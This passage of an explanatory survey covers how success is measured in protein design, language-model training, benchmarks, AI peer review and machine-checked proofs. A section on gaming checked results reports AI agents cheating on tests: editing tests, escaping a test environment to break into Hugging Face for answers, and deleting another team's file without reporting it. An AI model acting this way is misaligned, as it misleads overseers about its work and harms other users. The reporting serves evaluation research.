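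Counting how often a program chose the natural amino acid made some sense as a test, because the natural sequence was already known to work. In 2000, Kuhlman and Baker found that Rosetta chose the natural amino acid at 51% of positions in the tightly packed centres of proteins, but at only 27% of positions overall. In 2022, Justas Dauparas and colleagues introduced ProteinMPNN, a neural network trained on natural proteins to choose sequences for given shapes. It recovered 52.4% of the natural amino acids, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta on the same proteins.

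A good design can still get a low score, because many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape. Natural proteins can share a fold while having fewer than a quarter of their amino acids in common. Some amino acids in a natural protein help it function in the cell rather than make it stable, and others are probably accidents of evolution. A designer who wants a more stable protein may have good reason to change them.

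A high score does not guarantee success either. Sickle-cell disease results from a change to one of the 146 amino acids in a chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The altered chain has a recovery of 99.3%, but it makes haemoglobin clump together, which deforms red blood cells.

Dauparas and colleagues found direct evidence that choosing programs by recovery alone could mislead developers. When they added small random errors to the shapes used for training, the network recovered fewer natural amino acids from accurate structures, but AlphaFold 2 more often predicted that the sequences it designed would fold into the intended shape.

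### Computed checks on new designs

Recovery is no use for an entirely new protein, which has no natural sequence to compare with. Designers came to rely on a computed test called self-consistency:

1. A program proposes a shape.
2. Another program, such as ProteinMPNN, chooses a sequence for it.
3. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold 2, receives only the sequence and predicts its shape.
4. The design passes if the predicted shape is close to the proposed one, for example within 2 ångströms by root-mean-square distance, and the predictor is confident.

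This test accepts any sequence that is predicted to fold into the right shape, even if it looks unnatural. Its reliability depends on the predictor, but there was independent evidence that AlphaFold could identify accurate structures. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, AlphaFold ranked 150 server predictions for each target from the 2020 CASP round. It picked good predictions more reliably than any of the ranking methods entered that year, even without information from related sequences. In 2023, Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues checked this kind of filtering against laboratory results for designed proteins and found that it could raise the success rate nearly tenfold.

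AlphaFold becomes a less reliable check on designed proteins when a program searches for sequences that score well on it. In 2022, Basile Wicky and colleagues designed proteins by repeatedly changing random sequences until AlphaFold 2 predicted their shapes with high confidence. Most of these proteins were insoluble when bacteria produced them. ProteinMPNN then generated new sequences for the same kinds of shape, and 73 of the 96 tested were soluble. The original shapes had been reasonable, but the search had found sequences that scored well on AlphaFold 2 without producing usable proteins.

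OpenAI drew a similar distinction in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes a model for protein engineering. It wrote that computed tests of such models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. Computed checks still save much laboratory work. They are best at removing designs that are likely to fail, and a laboratory has to test the rest.

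### Generative models and laboratory hit rates

Many protein designers want to make binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. They usually measure success by the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues used Rosetta-based methods to design binders for 12 targets, but they had to test 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target, and well under 1% bound.

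RFdiffusion, published by Joseph Watson, Baker and colleagues in 2023, required testing far fewer designs. The researchers added random noise to known protein structures and trained a network to remove it. To design a binder, the program starts with noise next to the target and turns it into a protein shape step by step. ProteinMPNN then supplies a sequence, and AlphaFold 2 filters the results. The team tested 95 designs for each of five targets and counted a design as a success if its binding signal was at least half that of a known binder. By this standard, 19% succeeded, including at least one for every target.

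Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo followed in 2024. The company tested fewer than 200 designs for each of eight targets. For seven targets, between 9% and 88% of the designs bound, with the highest rate for a viral protein called BHRF1. None bound to the eighth, TNF-alpha, a protein involved in inflammation. The best designs bound 3 to 300 times as strongly as earlier designed binders for the same targets.

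BindCraft, by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, uses AlphaFold 2 both to design binders and to check them. It repeatedly changes a protein's sequence to raise AlphaFold 2's confidence score for binding to the target. To reduce the risk that a design scores well without binding, it then redesigns most of the sequence outside the contact area with a version of ProteinMPNN and checks the result with a version of AlphaFold 2 trained only on single proteins. The researchers usually tested a few dozen designs or fewer for each target. They counted any clearly detectable binding as a success, and their hit rates ranged from 10% to 100%, with an average of about 46%.

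Each of these teams chose its own targets and tests, whereas open competitions test everyone's designs against the same target in the same laboratory. In 2024, the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio invited anyone to design a binder for EGFR, a receptor involved in many cancers. In the first round, 5 of about 200 tested designs bound, and in the second, 53 of 400 did. The strongest binder was a modified version of cetuximab, an existing cancer drug, so the results don't separate skill at inventing proteins from skill at improving known ones.

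Competitions can also compare designs with proteins found through laboratory searches. The company Aureka (2026) announced that it had won AIntibody, an antibody-design competition with blinded testing, and that its design had outperformed the best experimental result. This is the winner's own account, but a comparison with an existing laboratory method is more informative than a hit rate alone.

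### Designs from a general-purpose model

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that a general-purpose language model could do part of this work. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a binder should attach. The model reasoned about possible contacts and wrote code to construct small proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

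Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports 18 hits for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. GPT-6.2 produced the shapes, a version of ProteinMPNN supplied the amino acids, and two specialised structure predictors filtered the designs before testing. The 10.9% therefore measures the whole process rather than GPT-6.2 alone.

A second experiment tested GPT-6.2's choice of amino acids more directly. The model wrote new sequences for existing small binders, and 26 of 42 designs for VEGF-A still bound it. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), the typical VEGF-A design differed from the original at half of its positions. That is a native sequence recovery of 50%, which would have looked mediocre even though most of the designs bound their target.

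OpenAI also used MotifBench, a computed test in which a program must build a protein around a specified structural feature. An unreleased internal model met the requirements in 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General-purpose models were much worse at predicting a complete structure from a sequence. Faisal reports an average TM-score of 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model and 0.93 for a specialised predictor. OpenAI acknowledged that memorisation might have raised scores on some of its computed tests because the structures were already public. CASP avoids this problem by using unpublished structures.

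### Why hit rates are hard to compare

The table lists the main results side by side, but the order of the percentages isn't a ranking of the methods.

| Source of designs | Targets | Designs tested | Definition of success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 5 | 95 per target | At least half the signal of a known binder | 19% |
| AlphaProteo | 8 | Fewer than 200 per target | Binding in the company's tests | 0–88% by target |
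| BindCraft | About 12 | Usually a few dozen or fewer per target | Detectable binding | 10–100% by target |
| EGFR competition, second round | 1 | 400 | Detectable binding | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 with specialised programs | 5 | 322 | Evidence of binding | 10.9% |

Targets differ greatly in difficulty. When GPT-6.2 rewrote the sequences of existing binders, 85% of the designs for MDM2 still bound, but only 14% of those for PD-1 did, with the same model and laboratory. Three of OpenAI's five targets for new binders had also been among RFdiffusion's five, and those three produced only 9 of OpenAI's 35 hits. The overall rates of 10.9% and 19% therefore come from different mixes of targets.

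Filtering designs before the laboratory test can change the hit rate even more. Suppose a program generates 1,000 designs, of which 50 would bind. A team that tests 200 at random can expect about 10 hits, a rate of 5%. Another team filters the same 1,000 designs first and tests 100, including 30 that bind. Its hit rate is 30%, six times as high. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI made this point about its own result and added that the rate also depends on what counts as binding.

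The definition of binding matters because attachment is a matter of degree. In the simplest case, if the binder's concentration is c, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is:

share attached = c / (c + K)

K is the dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached, so a smaller K means stronger binding. In a test at 10 micromolar, a weak binder with a K of 10 micromolar attaches to half of the target molecules and may well count as a hit. In a test at 0.1 micromolar, it attaches to only 1% and would probably count as a failure.

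Small tests also add uncertainty. If 5 of 10 designs bind, the measured hit rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. To compare two programs fairly, one laboratory would have to test a reasonable number of designs from each, using the same targets, filters and definition of success.

### Binding as a proxy for a useful medicine

A protein can bind its target without having a useful effect. Some cancer cells carry PD-L1, which protects them by attaching to PD-1 on immune cells. A medicine aimed at PD-L1 has to block that contact. A protein that attaches elsewhere on PD-L1 may not block it, but would still count as a hit in a simple binding test.

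A medicine must also bind only to its target, survive in the body long enough to work, and avoid provoking a harmful immune reaction. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, notes that OpenAI's designs had not yet been tested for specificity, stability, biological activity, safety or effectiveness as treatments. OpenAI planned to test next whether such proteins have the intended effect after they bind, such as killing cancer cells.

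Success in animals doesn't guarantee success in people either. In 2019, Daniel-Adriano Silva, Baker and colleagues described a designed protein that imitated IL-2, a natural signal that activates immune cells. It bound the intended receptors and worked against tumours in mice. The company Neoleukin took a version into human trials but dropped it in 2022.

A designed protein did reach patients in another form that year, when South Korea approved the COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione. The vaccine carries pieces of the virus on a tiny particle that Baker's colleagues designed with Rosetta, years before the generative models. The main trial, with about 4,000 adults, compared the antibodies produced after this vaccine with those produced after AstraZeneca's. Antibody levels are also a proxy, here for protection from disease, but earlier vaccine trials had shown that the two were related.

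## Language models: from human examples and ratings to checked results, 2022–2026

Most tasks that people give language models, such as writing a fair summary or a tactful letter, have no test comparable to the laboratory experiments that check protein designs. Developers therefore relied first on examples written by people and then on people's ratings. They turned to automatic checks mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known result or run the code.

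### Human text, demonstrations and ratings

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it a huge amount of text and adjust its weights to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since documents written by people contain both patterns.

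In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they turned such a model into an assistant, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. This was supervised learning of the kind Tesauro had used for Neurogammon, with contractors in place of a backgammon expert.

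Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so the contractors next ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The difference between two of these numbers predicts which answer a person will prefer:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. A difference of 3 raises it to 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. This is the Elo formula from chess on another scale, with one unit of reward worth about 174 rating points. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people actually made. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, with r as the reward and a penalty for differing too much from the version that imitated the demonstrations.

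The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. OpenAI had hired the contractors and told them what to look for, so they were not independent judges. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

Ratings let a model produce better work than the contractors could write themselves, but only as far as the contractors could recognise good work. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions about a long text were right. Training the model on ratings did not make its answers more accurate, but it led people to accept more of the wrong ones.

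### R1-Zero: rewards for answers a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations or ratings. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they suspected human examples of reasoning would stop the model from finding better ways to reason. They began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic.

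The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first was for correct answers. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For a programming problem, the computer ran the model's code on prepared tests. The model earned the second part by writing its reasoning between two markers before answering, whatever the quality of that reasoning.

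The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, while limiting how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

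Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew to thousands of tokens on hard problems, and it increasingly went back over its steps or tried another approach, as when an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and broke off its algebra.

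DeepSeek ran this test itself, but the contest's organisers had set the problems and the answers, so the score did not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The score does not show whether the reasoning was sound, because a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument.

R1-Zero also relied more on human work than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. People wrote most of DeepSeek's pretraining text, and such text includes worked solutions and passages in which people catch their own mistakes. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that good problems and a reliable checker bring it out.

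### Why DeepSeek put human-style data back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, for which it had received no training beyond pretraining. To build R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained on those first. It then trained the model on checked answers, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. Later stages added examples of ordinary writing and rewards for answers that people would prefer.

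The table gives scores in per cent at several points. AlpacaEval asks another language model which of two answers is better.

| Test | R1-Zero | Human-style examples only | After training on checked answers | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
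| Following exact instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The human-style examples made the model much better at following instructions, while the checked answers mainly improved its mathematics. The released R1 slightly beat R1-Zero on the AIME but did worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Guo and colleagues found that the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. They accepted this because people could read the output, a trade-off close to the one Michie had recommended to designers of chess programs.

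The ratings used to train R1 to be helpful came from a model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times, in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model. They used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training could teach R1 to exploit the reward model's faults. For the same reason, they used no learned reward model for mathematics and programming.

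### HealthBench and the physicians' edits

Medicine has few answers that a program can check in this way. In May 2025, OpenAI released *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should include or subtracts points for something harmful. If the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 20 points, and an answer earns 14 of them but loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion, it scores (14 − 4)/20, or 50%.

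OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to some of the conversations. Those working without AI scored far below the models. Others could read models' answers first and try to improve on them. Their versions scored higher on average than the originals when those came from models available in September 2024, but no higher when they came from April 2025 models.

GPT-4.1, the model that judged whether each answer met the physicians' criteria, was not independent. OpenAI had built it, the test and most of the models being compared. GPT-4.1 had also written some of the April 2025 answers that the physicians were trying to improve. However, OpenAI showed that GPT-4.1's decisions matched physicians' decisions about as well as physicians' decisions matched one another's.

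The scoring may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. A long list of criteria favours answers that cover many points, and physicians don't normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window. The results show that physicians could no longer raise a score based on other physicians' criteria, but OpenAI did not test whether their changes would have helped patients.

### Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

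Exams seem to need less judgement, since answers are checked against a key. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, with 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and the best model in the original paper scored 8%.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. For example, the answer key listed oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid. A later review for the exam's organisers found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health.

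Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to increase the share with wrong answers in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. If models solve 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those remain. Almost all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. Their share rises from 5% to about 34% (50 of 145). Expert reviewers could have caught such errors, but the organisers had told them they need not fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

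*HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam, using both specialists and models. About a quarter of the questions passed unchanged, nearly half passed after revision, and the rest were published as disputed. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, so some of their apparent errors had been errors in the answer key. Using models to help find the errors is a slight weakness, since a reviewer may be more likely to doubt an answer that several models reject.

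The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond as part of the company's current index and the original as a legacy test.

The specialists who wrote the answer key were independent of the companies whose models they tested, but their independence did not prevent these errors. Errors also appear in MMLU, an older and easier test, where an audit cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found them in 6.5% of the answers. Such an error rate matters most when comparing models that score over 90%.

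### AI and expert peer reviews

Scientific peer reviews can't be checked against a correct answer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared human and AI reviews of 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good; 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers in two versions, one with only the instructions the experts had received and one with its own instructions and web search.

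OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each of the 134 human reviews with Claude's review of the same paper. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Claude's reviews won 132 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked Claude's review higher in at least 87% of pairs on separate qualities such as methods or use of sources.

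Different companies developed GPT-5.5 and Claude, but two models trained on similar text may still share preferences, much as KataGo and its self-play opponent shared a blind spot. To check for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and also compared reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude's reviews kept their advantage in both comparisons. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, also preferred Claude's in 26 of 30 judgements.

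The editors had not read the papers, so they could judge whether a review was clear and thorough but often not whether it was right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, repeats an objection that they may not have been specialists in the subjects either. Erz also objects that a language model listed the qualities on which the judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked this list against one made by people. That objection matters more for the comparisons on each quality than for the overall result, which came from a direct choice between two reviews.

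A count of factual errors is better evidence, because it comes from checking the reviews against the papers. In the version without web search, Claude's claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it. Claude's lower error rate makes it less likely that its reviews won by sounding good.

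King and Worthington did not test whether authors improved their papers more after reading one kind of review than another. They help run rapidPeer and disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although the result does not favor the service's reviewers. Turner thinks that the study supports using AI to help authors but that an accountable editor must still decide what a journal publishes.

Comparing reviews in pairs also doesn't show what reviewers add as a group. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human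 panel did. An editor could replace one human reviewer with a model and lose little variety, but replacing the whole panel would lose a lot, even if each AI review were better than the human one it replaced.

The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on several points, including technical accuracy. The conference had labelled the AI reviews and made the survey optional, so the results are weaker evidence than a blinded comparison.

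### The case for keeping experts as the standard

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert judgement cannot be replaced. It relies on psychological research which found that people develop sound intuition in fields with regular patterns, if they get feedback on their decisions over many years. A novice reading an answer about an illness may notice its tone and length, whereas a clinician checks whether it recognises an emergency. Two language models can both rate an answer as balanced when an expert would not.

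They propose copying the experts' way of judging. They interview senior specialists about real answers from AI systems, turn the specialists' reasoning into written standards, and have other experts apply the standards to a set of examples. They then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the experts' labels. This is close to how Shortliffe's group built MYCIN, except that the automated judge grades advice instead of giving it.

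Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on answers about the news. Two experts judged whether answers were neutral, and their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a different measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It also judged the quality of cited sources much better than leading models without the experts' standards.

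These results show that the judge had learned the experts' standards, but not that the standards are right. The experts who supplied the standards were independent of the AI companies, but Goldfarb and colleagues work with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges. News is also a difficult case for their theory, because an expert who calls an answer neutral rarely gets feedback on whether that was correct.

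Goldfarb and colleagues' position is strongest where the only ground truth is what informed people think. "Neutral", for example, may mean little more than acceptable to fair-minded experts with different views, in which case agreement with them is the right measure. A diagnosis is different, because later tests can show that the experts were wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues want their method to cover both kinds of question.

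Margondai and colleagues also argue that a company cannot credibly grade its own products, however good its models become. This argument doesn't require experts to know more than the models. They support it with a review of examples in which AI has outperformed experts, most of which rest on the developer's own tests. In one, a system from researchers affiliated with Microsoft correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had not allowed them to search for information or consult colleagues.

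Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding when a model can replace human labellers. It leaves out one labeller at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. Because the rest of the group sets the standard, the test can show that a model labels better than a typical member, but it can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes.

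### How models game checked results

Automatic checks don't rely on human opinion, but they cover only what their designer thought to test. Suppose the task is to write code that recognises prime numbers, and the tests try 7, 10 and 13. Code that answers "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else passes all three. It gets the same reward as a real solution, and if a model finds it more often than a real solution, training will make it more common. Adding tests helps, but a model that can edit files may change the tests instead of solving the task.

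Models that work as agents, taking many steps on a computer, have more ways to cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

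In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a store of compiled code that several teams shared. A check of free disk space would have counted its run as a success, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

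The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
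| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the first two models means little with only 25 scenarios, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Google DeepMind's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so reinforcement learning does not produce one fixed rate of cheating. Gray Swan wrote and ran the test itself and keeps the scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. The rates apply to its chosen scenarios and don't measure how often an agent will cheat in everyday work.

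They also include only the cheating that Gray Swan recognised. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and language models are unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in a well-known set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. The program reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but it can miss an agent that finds a different one.

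## Mathematics: machine-checked proofs and the question of understanding, 2026

Proof checkers are much harder to game than software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. In 2026, AI systems proved many new theorems in a form that these checkers could verify. Mathematicians could then be confident that a theorem was true even if nobody, including the person who announced it, fully understood the proof.

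### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out an argument down to the basic rules of logic. Suppose the theorem is that the square of an even whole number n is even. By definition, n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. Multiplying both sides by n gives n² = n × (k + k), and the distributive law turns this into n² = nk + nk. The right-hand side is a whole number added to itself, so n² is even. A proof checker accepts the proof only if a rule or an earlier theorem permits each step.

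Most mathematicians who use a proof checker use Lean, together with Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that they can cite without reproving. Writing formal proofs by hand is still very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

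Lean has many tools for writing proofs, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether to accept one. A fault in the other tools doesn't matter as long as the kernel works. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models helped people find several faults in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a fault instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked, but he still wrote con-leche, a separate checker formally proven to be unable to accept a false proof.

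### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even with a sound kernel, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem says. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Someone who forgot this might try to disprove the theorem as follows:

- *Statement:* there are natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.
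- *Proof:* take a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Then 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the opposite case, a version of the theorem that nobody could prove because it does not exclude zero and is therefore false.

An expert can spot a mistake like this when the code is two lines long, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib.

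The code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system may change the argument of a written proof while turning it into code that Lean accepts. Lean then checks the new argument, and any error in the written one remains. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. The mismatch matters to anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true, but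 the Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem if its formal statement is right.

### The four colour theorem and Thurston's view

Mathematicians had argued about proofs that nobody could read since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They began by assuming that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few regions as possible. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and argued, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that none of the arrangements could occur in such a map, so no such map can exist.

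The computer proof of the four colour theorem took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat that work by hand. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the result meant relying on something like an experiment. Other critics complained that the long list of cases did not explain why four colours are enough. The part done by hand was also hard to check. Four mathematicians tried in the 1990s, gave up, and produced their own simpler proof, which also used a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which resolved the doubts about correctness but not the complaint that the proof explained too little.

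The topologist William Thurston thought this complaint had been the real issue. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that the controversy showed that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding.

Thurston drew partly on his own career. As a young man, he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began leaving the subject. He established the results in his papers but did not convey how he thought about them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others were able to build on them.

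### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification theorem, each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and few people could claim to have checked it all.

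In October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published proof were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it a different way.

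The errors show that expert referees can miss a faulty argument for decades. But the classification itself survived, which supports the experts' judgement. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem besides having checked every line of its proof.

The formal version still depends on definitions that people need to check. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final statement means, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to the same post, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a wrong definition left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make it easier to prove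 that every simple group is there, so a person has to look for mistakes of that kind.

Axiom's definitions are part of a library written by AI, whereas experts check what goes into Mathlib. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a popular library could affect every later theorem that used it.

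### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

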